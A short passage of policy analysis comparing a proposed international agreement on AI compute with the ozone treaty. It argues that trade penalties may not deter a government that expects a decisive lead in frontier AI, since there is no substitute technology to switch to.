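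A compute agreement could copy some of these terms, for example by selling chips only to members and sharing the benefits of permitted AI. But companies could afford to replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, so a country gained little by leaving that agreement. Developers have no comparable substitute for frontier AI, and a government that left a compute agreement might hope to gain a decisive lead. Trade penalties like those used to protect the ozone layer would probably not deter a government that expected such a lead.
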